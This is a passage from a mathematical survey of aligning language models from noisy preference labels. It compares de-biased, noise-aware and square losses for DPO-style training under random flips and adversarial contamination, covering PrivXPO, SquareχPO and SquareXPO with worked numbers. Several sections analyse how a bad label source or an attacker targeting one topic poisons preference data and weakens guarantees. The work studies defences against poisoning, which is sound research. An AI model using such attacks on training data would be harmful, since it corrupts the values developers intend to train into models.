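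Chains of comparisons like this can reverse the order of two responses. Suppose a response B has a true reward 1.5 above that of D, and labellers compare B only with D. The true reward of A is 0.5 above that of B, but plain DPO places A 0.08 above D and B 0.52 above D, so it ranks B first. The correct order is guaranteed only for pairs that labellers compare directly and the policy can fit separately.

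### A loss that is right on average

One way to correct the loss is to make its average over the flips equal the clean loss. Write $\ell(y) = -\log\sigma(y h)$ for the DPO loss on one pair. We need a function $f$ of the observed label that satisfies

$$(1-p)\,f(y) + p\,f(-y) = \ell(y) \qquad \text{for } y = +1 \text{ and } y = -1.$$

These are two equations in two unknowns, and their solution is the de-biased log loss:

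$$f(\tilde y) = \frac{(1-p)\,\ell(\tilde y) - p\,\ell(-\tilde y)}{1-2p} = \ell(\tilde y) - p\,c\,\tilde y\,h.$$

The second form follows from $\ell(-y) = \ell(y) + y h$. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, introduced this loss for DPO and called the method robust DPO. They derived it differently, by looking for a score whose log-odds are the same with and without flips.

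For example, suppose $p = 0.3$ and the policy implies a difference of 3 in favour of the response that the clean label marks as better. The clean loss is 0.05. The de-biased loss is $-2.20$ if the label is unchanged and $5.30$ if it is flipped. Weighted by their probabilities, 0.7 and 0.3, these average 0.05.

The loss on a single example can be far more extreme than the average. The term $-p\,c\,\tilde y\,h$ is linear in $h$, so the loss falls without limit as the policy agrees more strongly with the label. Chowdhury and colleagues show the same thing through the gradient, where each label's weight is the usual DPO weight plus $pc$ ($pc = 0.75$ at $p = 0.3$). The usual weight shrinks towards zero as the policy comes to agree with the label, but $pc$ stays constant.

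If a pair has only one label, the loss on that pair puts no limit on how strongly the policy can come to favour the response labelled as better, even if the label is wrong. The same happens with repeated labels whenever more than a share $1-p$ of them agree. In a real run, the policy is limited because all pairs share the same parameters and training stops after a finite number of steps. In their theory, Chowdhury and colleagues assume a bound on the size of the parameters.

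Under that assumption, they prove that random flips multiply the estimation error by $c$. Their main guarantee covers offline training of log-linear policies, whose log-probabilities are linear in known features, up to normalisation. If the starting model covers the features well, robust DPO on noisy labels needs about $c^2$ times as much data as plain DPO on clean labels to reach the same suboptimality gap.

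Practitioners had already tried a similar-looking formula with a plus sign:

$$(1-p)\,\ell(\tilde y) + p\,\ell(-\tilde y).$$

Eric Mitchell proposed conservative DPO in 2023. It applies label smoothing to DPO, replacing each hard label with a less certain one. This prevents overconfidence but does not undo the flips. The loss is lowest when the predicted preference equals $p + (1-2p)\tilde q$, where $p$ is the flip rate and $\tilde q$ is the preference in the noisy data. This is the clean preference after two rounds of flipping. At $p = 0.3$, a clean preference of 90% becomes 66% in the data and 56.4% in the fitted model.

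Chowdhury and colleagues compared the three losses by training GPT2-large, a small language model from 2019, to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, and they flipped 40% of 10,000 preference labels. After 1,000 steps, robust DPO reached an average reward of 0.99, the same as plain DPO trained on clean labels. On the flipped labels, plain DPO scored 0.88 and conservative DPO 0.83. Smoothing did help when they instead fitted a separate reward model and ran reinforcement learning against it. The average reward was then 0.78 with the uncorrected loss, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with the de-biased loss.

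This was a favourable test for the correction, because Chowdhury and colleagues knew the flip rate and kept only pairs with a clear difference in reward. They also trained on Anthropic's dialogue data, whose flip rate is unknown, so they tried four values for it and found that 0.1 worked best. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, robust DPO improved the win rate over the starting model by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for plain DPO and 39.2% for conservative DPO.

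### A loss for the labels as observed

The other correction leaves the labels alone and changes the prediction. Let $P = \sigma(\tilde y h)$ be the probability that the policy assigns to the observed label if nothing has flipped it. With flips, the probability of observing that label is $(1-p)P + p(1-P)$, so the noise-aware log loss is

$$-\log\big((1-2p)\,P + p\big).$$

This is ordinary maximum likelihood applied to the labels as they arrive. When $p$ is above zero, the expression inside the logarithm stays between $p$ and $1-p$, so the loss on any example lies between $-\log(1-p)$ and $-\log p$, or between 0.36 and 1.20 at $p = 0.3$.

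When a single pair has many labels and a share $s$ of them favours $a$, both corrected losses reach their minimum at a predicted preference of $(s-p)/(1-2p)$, provided that this number lies between 0 and 1. The two corrections differ in how strongly each label moves the policy before it reaches that minimum.

The table shows how strongly one label pushes the implied difference $h$ when $p = 0.3$ and the policy already has the correct value, $h = 3$. A positive number means the label raises $h$. The last column is the average over the labels that would arrive, 68.1% of which agree with the policy.

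| Loss | Label agrees | Label contradicts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | +0.05 | −0.95 | −0.27 |
| Label smoothing | −0.25 | −0.65 | −0.38 |
| De-biased | +0.80 | −1.70 | 0 |
| Noise-aware | +0.03 | −0.06 | 0 |

Plain DPO pulls a correct policy back towards the reference, and smoothing pulls it harder. The de-biased and noise-aware losses both leave the policy where it is on average, but the de-biased loss does so through large updates in opposite directions that cancel out, while the noise-aware loss hardly moves it.

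The small pushes from the noise-aware loss are a drawback when the policy strongly favours the wrong response. Suppose the true difference is large and positive but the policy implies $h = -10$. The average push from the noise-aware loss is then about 0.00003, compared with nearly 1 from the de-biased loss. The noise-aware loss treats labels that strongly contradict the policy as likely flips, so the labels that would correct the policy have almost no effect. Unlike the de-biased loss, it is not convex in $h$. Training from the reference policy starts at $h = 0$, where the noise-aware loss responds well to labels, but a bad early update could move the policy into the region where the loss is nearly flat.

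### Why the noise-aware loss seemed to waste data

The noise-aware loss has its minimum, on average, at the clean preference, although Chowdhury and colleagues rejected it as biased. They objected that its average over flips differs from the clean DPO loss, and that the log-odds of its predictions differ from the clean log-odds. Both differences exist, but neither shows that the method learns the wrong policy. The prediction inside the logarithm is for the possibly flipped label, so its log-odds should differ from the clean ones. The average loss is smallest where $(1-2p)P + p$ equals the observed probability. Since this expression increases with $P$ whenever $p < \tfrac12$, the only solution is the clean preference.

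A second doubt concerned how much data maximum likelihood needs. According to Weng and colleagues, Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan had earlier analysed maximum likelihood for private reward models and obtained only a suboptimal rate. That result motivated the de-biased loss, which later work adopted. Weng and colleagues proved that the suboptimal rate came from the analysis and that the noise-aware loss achieves the factor $c$ that the lower bounds require.

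Their proof has a simple idea: estimate the flipped probabilities first, and undo the flips only at the end.

1. Treat the flipped labels as clean labels from a different model, the one that predicts $(1-2p)P + p$. A standard result on maximum likelihood then bounds the total squared Hellinger distance between the fitted and true distributions of the observed labels. The bound is the excess loss plus $\log(|\Theta|/\delta)$, up to a constant, where $|\Theta|$ is the number of candidate models and $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure.
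2. The squared Hellinger distance is at least the squared total variation distance, which for two possible labels is the squared difference in probability. So the same bound holds for errors in the observed preference.
3. An error in the clean preference is exactly $c$ times the error in the observed preference, because the constant $p$ cancels when we subtract. Squared errors therefore grow by $c^2$.

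The fitted model's loss is no higher than the true model's, so its average squared error after $n$ labels is at most about $c^2\log(|\Theta|/\delta)/n$. At $p = 0.3$, estimating the observed preference to within 1 percentage point gives the clean preference to within 2.5 percentage points.

This is the same rescaling by $c$ that turned an average label of 0.32 back into 0.8, but it now happens in the analysis, so the algorithm never multiplies a single noisy label by a large number.

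Wu and colleagues had already proved a bound of the same order in October 2025, for reward models fitted to independently drawn offline data. Weng and colleagues' result also allows each new pair to depend on all earlier labels. Online training requires this because the labels determine the next policy.

### PrivXPO

With that result, Weng and colleagues converted XPO into an algorithm for flipped labels, PrivXPO. They describe it as a service that protects its users' answers by randomised response. As in XPO, each round compares a response from the current policy with one from the reference policy. The user decides which is better, and a randomiser on the user's side flips the answer with probability $p$ and sends the result, $\tilde y_t$, to the learner. The learner then chooses as $\pi_{t+1}$ the policy in $\Pi$ that minimises

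$$\lambda \sum_{i=1}^{t} \log \pi(b_i \mid x_i) \;-\; c^2 \sum_{i=1}^{t} \log\Big((1-2p)\,\sigma\big(\tilde y_i\, h_\pi(x_i,a_i,b_i)\big) + p\Big).$$

The first sum is XPO's exploration bonus, and the second is the noise-aware loss, which replaces the DPO loss. The factor $c^2$ compensates for the flips, which make two policies with similar predictions about $c^2$ times harder to tell apart using the loss. In the proof, the bonus strength $\lambda$ is also $c$ times its value without flips. The algorithm therefore explores more, relative to the rescaled loss, when the labels are less reliable. With $p = 0$, the procedure is exactly XPO.

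The learner can reuse the flipped labels any number of times without weakening the privacy guarantee, because nothing computed from them can reveal more about the original answers than the labels themselves do. The guarantee also covers the final choice among the policies in the run, as long as the learner makes it without access to the original answers.

With a suitable $\lambda$, the bound on the returned policy's gap is $c$ times the bound for XPO and holds with the same probability. Reaching the same guaranteed gap takes about $c^2$ times as many rounds, or slightly more because of the logarithms. In the earlier example with two policies, the bound fell below 1/8 after about 240 million rounds with clean labels, compared with about 2 billion at $p = 0.3$.

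The factor $c$ is unavoidable when $\beta$ is small, but the other factors come from XPO and can be very loose. XPO's assumptions also apply: the class contains the best regularised policy, the log-ratios have a known bound, and the learner finds the exact minimiser every round. Weng and colleagues relax the first assumption, adding a term to the bound for the approximation error when the class only comes close to the best policy. For log-linear policies, a term of the order of the number of features replaces $\log|\Pi|$. The noise adds two more assumptions: the flip rate is known, and it is the same for every pair.

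### Logarithmic regret under a fixed KL penalty

PrivXPO's bound holds for every $\beta$, so it does not exploit the faster rates that a strong KL penalty allows. Wu and colleagues prove such a rate for flipped labels. Their algorithm keeps two policies and updates both after each label:

- It fits a reward function to the flipped labels by least squares. The prediction for each label is the clean average label multiplied by $1-2p$.
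- The first policy is the best regularised policy for that reward.
- The second policy reweights the first by $e^{b/\beta}$, where the bonus $b$ is large for responses on which reward functions that fit the data still disagree.

Each new pair contains one response from each policy. With rewards between 0 and $B$, the regularised regret of the second policy is at most of order

$$\frac{c^2\, e^{2B}\, d\, \log(N T/\delta)}{\beta},$$

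where $N$ is the number of candidate reward functions and $d$ is a version of the eluder dimension for pairs. (In the paper, $\beta$ stands for the inverse of the $\beta$ used here.)

Flips multiply the reward error by $c$, and the regularised gap is quadratic in that error, so the factor is $c^2$ here rather than $c$ as in PrivXPO's bound. The faster rate therefore takes more rounds to become useful when labels are flipped. If we ignore all other factors and set $\beta = 0.1$, the logarithmic expression falls below $\sqrt T$ after about 8,000 rounds with clean labels. At $p = 0.3$, it takes about 80,000 rounds to fall below $c\sqrt T$.

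Weng and colleagues state a similar rate for the noise-aware loss, a gap of order $c^2/(\beta T)$ up to logarithmic factors. To get it, they insert their error bound into an existing analysis of online learning from rewards and say that this analysis extends easily to preferences.

Neither result comes with a practical algorithm. To compute the bonus, Wu and colleagues' learner must search over all pairs of reward functions that fit the data, which is infeasible for a language model. They leave an efficient algorithm with logarithmic regret as an open problem. They test only their offline method, which uses the noise-aware loss and then lowers the estimated reward of poorly covered responses.

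That test used a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 38,821 pairs from Anthropic's data, with labels flipped at three privacy levels. The last column of the table shows the number of pairs divided by $c^2$, which is roughly the number of unflipped labels that would carry the same information.

| Privacy $\varepsilon$ | Flip rate | Win rate | Equivalent unflipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 11.9% | 60.7% | 22,500 |
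| 0.5 | 37.8% | 55.4% | 2,300 |
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 53.0% | 97 |

The starting model scored 53.8%, so training gave no benefit at the strictest privacy level, which is unsurprising with the equivalent of 97 labels. Plain DPO without added flips scored 70.4%, but that comparison mixes the effect of privacy with the difference between DPO and training against a separate reward model.

### Comparing the corrected losses in training

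The de-biased and noise-aware losses have the same guaranteed rate, so Weng and colleagues tested whether they also perform alike in practice, with a square loss as a third option. Their de-biased version follows *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025), which reduces both RLHF and DPO under linear assumptions to estimating the parameters of a logistic regression.

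All the runs trained GPT2-large offline at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, which gives a flip rate of 37.8% and a noise factor of 4.1. The first dataset contained 1,697 pairs of financial answers written by GPT-4o, with the low-risk answer preferred. The second was a sample of the same size from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, restricted to pairs with one safe and one unsafe response. Weng and colleagues ran every loss with five random seeds. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model then compared the trained model's answers with those of the starting model.

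On the financial data, the three losses had win rates between 63.8% and 65.8%. On the safety data, the win rate was 61.5% for the noise-aware loss, 62.0% for the de-biased loss and 61.6% for the square loss. The standard deviation across seeds on the safety data was between 2 and 3 points, much larger than the differences between the losses.

The experiment could not have detected a modest advantage. Each win rate on the safety data rests on 850 judgements, which alone gives a standard error of about 1.7 points. The 1,442 flipped training labels carried only about as much information as 86 unflipped ones. Weng and colleagues also report no run with the uncorrected loss, so we cannot tell from their results how much any correction helps. The training was offline, so PrivXPO itself remains untested. Differences in how strongly single labels move the policy could matter more online, where an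 early update changes which responses are generated next.

### When the assumed flip rate is wrong

A developer who wants to correct for careless annotators has to guess the flip rate. Suppose the true rate is $p$ and the developer assumes $p'$. If the policy can fit each pair separately, every pair has many labels, and all pairs share the same flip rate, then both corrected losses lead to a fitted preference $\hat q$ with

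$$\hat q - \tfrac12 = \frac{1-2p}{1-2p'}\,\big(q - \tfrac12\big).$$

If the developer assumes a flip rate of 0.2 and the true rate is 0.3, every preference margin, meaning the distance from an even split, is multiplied by $0.4/0.6$ and so shrinks by a third. The 90% preference becomes 76.7%, and the reward difference becomes 1.19 instead of 2.20. Collecting more labels does not remove this error, because the estimate converges to the wrong value. The result is still more accurate than the 66% obtained with no correction.

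If the developer guesses too high, the correction exaggerates preferences. With an assumed flip rate of 0.3 and a true rate of 0.2, every preference's margin over 50% grows by half. An 80% preference becomes 95%, and any preference above 83.3% would have to exceed 100%. For those preferences, the fitted reward difference grows without limit under both losses. The noise-aware loss approaches a finite value as its gradient fades, but the de-biased loss keeps falling, and its average gradient shrinks but levels off above zero. Guessing low is therefore safer, especially with the de-biased loss.

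The flip rate is hard to tune on held-out data. Chowdhury and colleagues chose 0.1 for the dialogue data by measuring how often the policy ranked held-out pairs in the same order as the labels. With enough data, this measure would barely change with the assumed rate, because a wrong rate changes the size of the learned difference between two responses but not their order. In a finite run, it can still favour one value because the rate also affects how fast and how stably the policy learns.

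Rewards must be consistent across pairs, which gives a better test. Suppose A is 2.20 better than B and B is 2.20 better than C, and the developer again assumes a flip rate of 0.2 instead of the true 0.3. The corrected labels imply a difference of 1.19 for each pair, so A should be 2.38 better than C. But the corrected labels comparing A with C imply a difference of only 1.55. The mismatch shows that the model of the labels is wrong, although intransitive preferences or a flip rate that varies from pair to pair could also produce it.

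### One label on three pairs or three labels on one

Another common remedy is to collect three labels for each pair and keep the majority. Suppose the three annotators would all give the same clean label and each answer flips independently with probability 0.3. The majority is wrong when at least two of the three flip, which has probability

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 = 0.216.$$

This lowers the factor $c^2$ from 6.25 to 3.10. But each pair now needs three labels, so matching the accuracy of one clean label takes $3 \times 3.10 = 9.3$ labels instead of 6.25. With the same number of labels, labelling three pairs once each is better than labelling one pair three times.

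The same conclusion holds at every flip rate below one half. When flips are very rare, taking the majority requires about 3 times as many labels, because the second and third labels are nearly always redundant. When $p$ is close to one half, it requires about 1.33 times as many, because the majority discards information about how close the vote was.

This calculation assumes that labels are the only cost, that new pairs are as informative as old ones, and that the learner corrects for the remaining flips at the right rate. If producing a pair costs more than labelling it, repeated labels can be worthwhile. For example, if generating two long responses costs as much as five labels, matching one clean label costs as much as 37.5 labels with one label per pair and 24.8 with a majority vote over three labels per pair.

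Repeated labels can also help estimate the flip rate. Two independently flipped copies of the same clean label agree with probability $1-2p(1-p)$, which is 58% at $p = 0.3$ and 68% at $p = 0.2$. A few hundred pairs with two labels each are enough to distinguish these two rates. The method overestimates the flip rate when the second annotator forms a fresh judgement, because the Bradley-Terry randomness then adds disagreements that are not flips. If the true flip rate is 30%, the estimate would be 34% on a 90% preference and 48% on a 55% preference.

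## Replacing the log loss with a square loss when labels are contaminated

The corrected log losses undo flips that occur at the same known rate on every pair. Contamination can shift each pair by a different, unknown amount, so no formula can undo it. An algorithm can at best keep the damage close to the unavoidable minimum. Two algorithms, one offline and one online, have guarantees of this kind. Both keep an existing training procedure and replace the logarithm in the loss with a square.

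### How a few bad labels mislead the log loss

If a policy gives a label probability $P$, the log loss of that label is $-\log P$, which has no upper limit. A label with probability one in a thousand costs 6.9, and one with probability one in a million costs 13.8. The square loss instead compares the label $y$ with the average label that the policy predicts:

$$(m - y)^2, \qquad m = 2\sigma(h) - 1.$$

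Both $m$ and $y$ lie between -1 and +1, so the loss on any one label is at most 4. The square loss is four times the Brier score, which was introduced in 1950 for weather forecasts.

Suppose the better response in every pair truly wins 99.9% of comparisons, and the learner has to choose between a policy that predicts 99.9% and one that predicts 75%. If 5% of the labels come from a source that always picks the worse response, the better response wins only 94.9% of the recorded comparisons.

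| Candidate's prediction | Average log loss | Average square loss |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% (true) | 0.353 | 0.203 |
| 75% | 0.344 | 0.352 |

The log loss selects the wrong candidate, no matter how many labels are collected. The 5.1% of labels that contradict the true policy account for nearly all of that policy's log loss. If the reward difference were above about 13.9, the log loss would rank even a policy that predicts 50% on every pair above the true policy.

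Minimising the square loss selects the candidate whose predictions are closest to the observed preferences. Contamination moves an observed preference by at most $\alpha$. With enough labels, the selected candidate's predictions therefore have a root-mean-square distance over pairs of at most $\alpha$ from the observed preferences and at most $2\alpha$ from the true ones.

This advantage depends on the learner choosing from a limited set of candidates. If the policy could fit every pair separately, both losses would lead it to 94.9%. A language model shares its parameters across all pairs, so it lies somewhere between these two cases.

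### Combining the square loss with the correction for flips

When labels have also been flipped at a known rate, the learner multiplies each observed label $z$ by the noise factor $c$ and uses

$$(m - c\,z)^2.$$

Without contamination, the average of $cz$ is the clean average label, so the average loss is smallest at the true preference. This loss is $c^2$ times the least-squares loss that Wu and colleagues used for flipped labels.

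With the square loss, a single label can change the difference between two policies' losses by at most $4c$, which is 10 at $p = 0.3$. This change has no upper bound under the de-biased log loss.

The square loss also limits how far a bad label can move a confident policy. If the policy predicts 99.9%, a contradicting label pushes the implied reward difference with a strength of 1.00 under the log loss but only 0.008 under the square loss (with $c = 1$). The drawback, as with the noise-aware log loss, is that good labels barely correct a policy that is confidently wrong. The guarantees below assume that the learner finds the exact minimum of the square loss, even though the loss is not convex in the implied reward difference.

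### SquareχPO, the offline method

Zhou and colleagues introduced this loss for preference training in SquareχPO, which learns from a fixed dataset. It modifies χPO, a 2024 variant of DPO that adds a second penalty, the chi-squared divergence, to the KL divergence. In the formula for the implied reward, χPO replaces the logarithm of the probability ratio $u = \pi(a \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)$ with

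$$\phi(u) = u + \log u.$$

With the extra $u$, large departures from the reference policy require a much larger implied reward. Making a response 100 times as probable as under the reference policy takes an implied reward of $4.6\beta$ in DPO and $104.6\beta$ in χPO. The policy therefore stays closer to responses that the dataset covers. As a result, the guarantee requires the data to cover only the comparison policy, not every policy in the class.

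SquareχPO keeps this formula and changes only the loss. IPO also uses a square loss, but it squares the error in the log-ratio, which is unbounded. SquareχPO first passes the implied reward difference through the sigmoid.

For $n$ labels and a suitable $\beta$, Zhou and colleagues proved that the plain reward gap has at most the order

$$c\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}} + \sqrt{\alpha} \quad\text{or}\quad c\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}} + \sqrt{c\,\alpha},$$

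multiplied by a factor for the reward range and the coverage of the data. The first bound applies when contamination comes before the flips and the second when it comes after them. These bounds are not limited to linear models, but $\sqrt\alpha$ is far above the lower bound of order $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.01$, the two are 0.1 and 0.01.

Zhou and colleagues also tested SquareχPO on the financial answers described earlier, with the same model and flip rate and with $\alpha = 0.1$. When contamination came before the flips, the win rate against the starting model was 67.0% for SquareχPO and 64.2% for χPO. When the flips came first, the win rates were 60.0% and 59.8%.

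This is weak evidence for robustness to contamination. With about 170 test prompts, sampling error alone is nearly 4 points per run, and the results average only five runs. The baseline was also ordinary χPO, which does not correct for flipped labels, so the comparison does not separate the effect of that correction from the effect of changing the loss.

The contamination in the test was also unusually mild, because every bad label was the reverse of the correct one, at the same rate on all pairs. The combined effect is the same as flipping labels at random at a rate of 40.2% when contamination comes first and 44.0% when the flips come first. At those rates, the 1,442 training labels carry about as much information as 55 and 21 unflipped labels, respectively, which may explain why win rates were lower when the flips came first.

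### How the error falls from the square root of alpha to alpha

Zhou and colleagues expected that a better proof would improve their bound. Weng and colleagues supplied one in 2026, without changing SquareχPO.

Write $m^*$ for the clean average label on a pair, which is 0.8 for a 90% preference. Let $\mu$ be the average of the rescaled label $cz$ after contamination. If contamination comes first, the flips and the rescaling cancel on average, so

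$$\mu = (1-\alpha)\,m^* + \alpha\, b, \qquad |\mu - m^*| = \alpha\,|b - m^*| \le 2\alpha,$$

where $b$ is the average label from the bad source. At $\alpha = 0.05$, the average label moves by at most 0.1, or 5 percentage points of preference. If contamination comes after the flips, the rescaling also multiplies the bad labels by $c$, and the shift is at most $2c\alpha$.

The rest of the argument relies on an identity for square losses. For any prediction $m$,

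$$\mathbb{E}(m - cz)^2 - \mathbb{E}(\mu - cz)^2 = (m-\mu)^2.$$

The true policy predicts $m^*$, so its average loss exceeds the lowest possible value by at most $(2\alpha)^2$. With unlimited data, the fitted policy's prediction $\hat m$ has a loss no higher than the true policy's. Therefore $\hat m$ is within $2\alpha$ of $\mu$ and within $4\alpha$ of $m^*$, which gives a squared error of at most $16\alpha^2$.

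The earlier proof compared the fitted policy directly with the true one. Because the fitted policy has the lower loss, rearranging gives

$$(\hat m - m^*)^2 \le 2\,(\hat m - m^*)(\mu - m^*).$$

Zhou and colleagues replaced $|\hat m - m^*|$ on the right with its largest possible value, 2. This bounds the squared error by $8\alpha$, so the bound on the error is of order $\sqrt\alpha$. Dividing both sides by $|\hat m - m^*|$ instead bounds the error by $4\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.05$, this lowers the bound on the error in the average label from 0.63 to 0.20.

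With a finite number of labels, the average squared error also contains a statistical term of order $c^2 \log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$. Weng and colleagues prove their version for data in which each pair may depend on all earlier labels, so it also applies to online training.

### SquareXPO, the online method

SquareXPO puts the square loss into XPO. It uses the ordinary DPO formula for the implied reward difference $h_\pi$, without the extra term from χPO, because exploration takes over the job of covering good responses. Each round runs as in PrivXPO: the user compares a response from the current policy with one from the reference policy, and randomised response flips the answer with probability $p$. The only change on the user's side is that contamination may replace the label before or after the flip. The learner adds the label it receives, $z_t$, to its data and chooses as $\pi_{t+1}$ the policy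 in $\Pi$ that minimises

$$\lambda \sum_{i=1}^{t} \log \pi(b_i \mid x_i) \;+\; \sum_{i=1}^{t} \Big(2\sigma\big(h_\pi(x_i,a_i,b_i)\big) - 1 - c\,z_i\Big)^2.$$

The first sum is XPO's exploration bonus, and the learner also chooses its final policy as XPO does. The paper's pseudocode subtracts the second sum, which would favour the policies that fit the labels worst. The proof requires adding it. The minus sign is correct in PrivXPO, where the corresponding sum is a log-likelihood.

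### The guarantees and the lower bounds

Write $L = \log(|\Pi|\,T/\delta)$. With probability at least $1-\delta$ and a suitable $\lambda$, the regularised gap of the returned policy satisfies

$$\text{contamination first: } \mathrm{Gap}(\hat\pi) \lesssim M\left(c\sqrt{\frac{L}{T}} + \alpha\right), \qquad \text{flips first: } \mathrm{Gap}(\hat\pi) \lesssim M\left(c\sqrt{\frac{L}{T}} + c\,\alpha\right),$$

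where

$$M = (V_{\max}+R_{\max})\, e^{2R_{\max}} \log T\, \sqrt{C_{\text{cov}}(\Pi)}.$$

The factor $M$ and the assumptions are those of XPO.

The table compares these terms with the minimax rates that Zhou and Zhang proved for a bandit with $K$ actions, divided by $T$ to give the loss per round.

| Source of error | Lower bound | SquareXPO |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling and random flips | $c\sqrt{K/T}$ | $M\,c\sqrt{L/T}$ |
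| Contamination before the flips | $\alpha$ | $M\,\alpha$ |
| Contamination after the flips | $c\,\alpha$ | $M\,c\,\alpha$ |

In every row, the dependence on $c$ and $\alpha$ agrees, and the dependence on $T$ agrees apart from logarithms. Weng and colleagues call the result near-optimal in this sense.

### When more labels stop helping

The first term in each bound shrinks as labels accumulate, and the second does not. With contamination first, the two are equal when

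$$T = \frac{c^2 L}{\alpha^2}.$$

When the flips come first, $c$ cancels, so the crossover is at $T = L/\alpha^2$ and does not depend on the flip rate. At $\alpha = 0.05$, the crossover is at $400\,L$ rounds when the flips come first and $400\,c^2 L$ rounds when they come second.

For a class of two policies and $\delta = 0.05$, the crossover comes after about 4,900 rounds if there are no flips. At $p = 0.3$, it comes after about 35,000 rounds if contamination happens before the flips, and after about 4,900 if the flips happen first. The table shows the sum of the two terms, before multiplication by $M$.

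| Rounds | No flips | $p = 0.3$, contamination first | $p = 0.3$, flips first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.153 | 0.307 | 0.382 |
| 10,000 | 0.086 | 0.140 | 0.215 |
| 100,000 | 0.062 | 0.081 | 0.156 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.054 | 0.060 | 0.135 |
| Unlimited | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.125 |

At the crossover, unlimited further labels could at most halve the sum. Past that point, reducing contamination helps more than collecting labels. In the last column, going from 100,000 rounds to a million lowers the sum by 0.021, while halving $\alpha$ at 100,000 rounds lowers it by 0.063.

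The crossover comes later for richer classes. If $\log|\Pi|$ is 1,000, it comes after about 400,000 rounds without flips, and after about 2.5 million rounds at $p = 0.3$ when contamination comes first.

These figures describe the guarantee, and actual performance may level off at a different point. The factor $M$ contains $\log T$, which also multiplies the contamination term, so in the example without flips the full bound starts to rise again after roughly 100,000 rounds. This rise seems to be a product of the proof, since the contamination itself does not get worse with time.

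### How close the bound is to optimal

The guarantee is near-optimal only if we ignore the factor $M$, which is large even for a small problem. With two policies, $R_{\max} = V_{\max} = 1$ and coverability 2, $M$ is about $21 \log T$, or 240 after 100,000 rounds. If we set the hidden constant to 1, the contamination term at $\alpha = 0.05$ is about 12. The true gap in this example cannot exceed 1, because the learner can always return the reference policy. The guarantee is therefore uninformative at this contamination rate, no matter how long the run is. The two-world argument, by comparison, gives a minimum plain loss of 0.053 per round.

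Part of the exponential factor reflects a real weakness of the algorithm. SquareXPO compares every response with one from the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy nearly always gives a weak response, and two good responses have rewards 5.0 and 2.8 above it. They beat the weak response 99.3% and 94.1% of the time. At $\alpha = 0.05$, contamination can make these two win rates look identical, so a learner limited to these comparisons cannot tell which good response is better, however much data it collects. In at least one of the two possible cases, it loses at least 1.1 in reward per round, about 20 times the general minimum.

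In a direct comparison, the better response would still be preferred in at least 86% of the recorded labels. Choosing stronger opponents, as SE-POPO does, would therefore reduce both the harm from contamination and the number of labels needed. The lower bound covers algorithms that choose their comparisons freely, so it does not reflect this disadvantage of a fixed opponent.

The lower bound also applies to plain reward, not to the regularised objective in SquareXPO's guarantee. A term linear in $\alpha$ is therefore too pessimistic when $\beta$ is large. At $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 1$, the two-world calculation gives a minimum regularised gap of only 0.0014.

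For that regime, Weng and colleagues state a faster rate for other algorithms, with contamination first:

$$\frac{d}{\beta T}\left(c^2 L + \alpha^2\right),$$

where $d$ is a version of the eluder dimension. Taken literally, this says that the harm from contamination disappears as $T$ grows. That cannot be right, because two worlds that produce identical data stay indistinguishable forever. The error bound they use allows a total squared error of order $T\alpha^2$ over $T$ rounds, not $\alpha^2$. With that correction the contamination term becomes $d\,\alpha^2/\beta$, which no longer shrinks with $T$ and has the same dependence on $\alpha$ and $\beta$ as the two-world minimum.

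### What the learner has to know

The loss contains $c$, so the learner must know the flip rate $p$. A wrong value of $p$ adds a lasting error, as it does with the corrected log losses.

The learner doesn't need to know whether contamination came before or after the flips, because the loss is the same in both cases. Weng and colleagues add that SquareχPO does not need to know $\alpha$ either. This is true of the loss, but both guarantees rely on a well-chosen setting: $\beta$ in the offline method and the bonus strength $\lambda$ in the online one. The proofs choose these settings using $\alpha$. In SquareXPO with contamination first, $\lambda$ is proportional to

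$$\sqrt{\frac{c^2 L}{T} + \alpha^2}.$$

If the learner sets $\lambda$ as though there were no contamination, the contamination term in the bound grows as $\alpha^2\sqrt T$, ignoring logarithms. A rough guess $\alpha'$ of the true contamination rate $\alpha$ is enough to prevent this. For large $T$, the bound is then proportional to $\alpha' + \alpha^2/\alpha'$, so guessing half or twice the true rate raises it by only a quarter compared with using $\alpha$ itself.

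### Which adversaries the proof allows

In the online proof, the bad source can adapt to the pair and to earlier rounds, but it cannot choose which labels to replace. Every label must come from the bad source with the same probability $\alpha$, which keeps the shift on each pair below $2\alpha$.

An attacker who targets one topic breaks this condition. If 5% of the prompts concern that topic and the attacker controls all their labels, the overall share of bad labels is still 5%, but the average label can shift by up to 2 on the targeted pairs. The root-mean-square shift across all pairs rises from at most 0.1 to as much as 0.45. In general it is of order $\sqrt\alpha$, so the improvement from $\sqrt\alpha$ to $\alpha$ is lost. Weng and colleagues leave stronger adaptive attacks on general policy classes as an open problem.

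### The log loss under contamination

Weng and colleagues also leave open whether the log loss can have a comparable guarantee under contamination. They explain that the square loss is bounded, which makes the effect of bad labels easy to control, while the log loss is unbounded.

This objection is weaker when labels are also flipped at a known rate, because the noise-aware log loss is bounded whenever $p$ is above zero. For unlimited data with contamination first, we can calculate how far it can go wrong. The true policy's predictions for the observed labels lie between $p$ and $1-p$, and contamination moves the observed preferences by at most $\alpha/c$. The true policy's average log loss therefore exceeds the lowest possible value by at most

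$$\frac{\alpha^2}{c^2\,p(1-p)}.$$

The fitted policy does at least as well. Pinsker's inequality, which bounds a difference in probability by the square root of half the KL divergence, then limits the root-mean-square error in the clean preference to

$$\left(1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2p(1-p)}}\right)\alpha.$$

At $p = 0.3$ this is about $2.5\alpha$, compared with $2\alpha$ for the square loss. It rises to about $8\alpha$ at $p = 0.01$ and grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero. The difficulty is therefore greatest when the labels are contaminated but not flipped, as in the example with 99.9% and 75%. The calculation does not cover finite data or pairs that depend on earlier labels, so it does not settle the question for online training.

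## Defending against a limited number of adversarial flips

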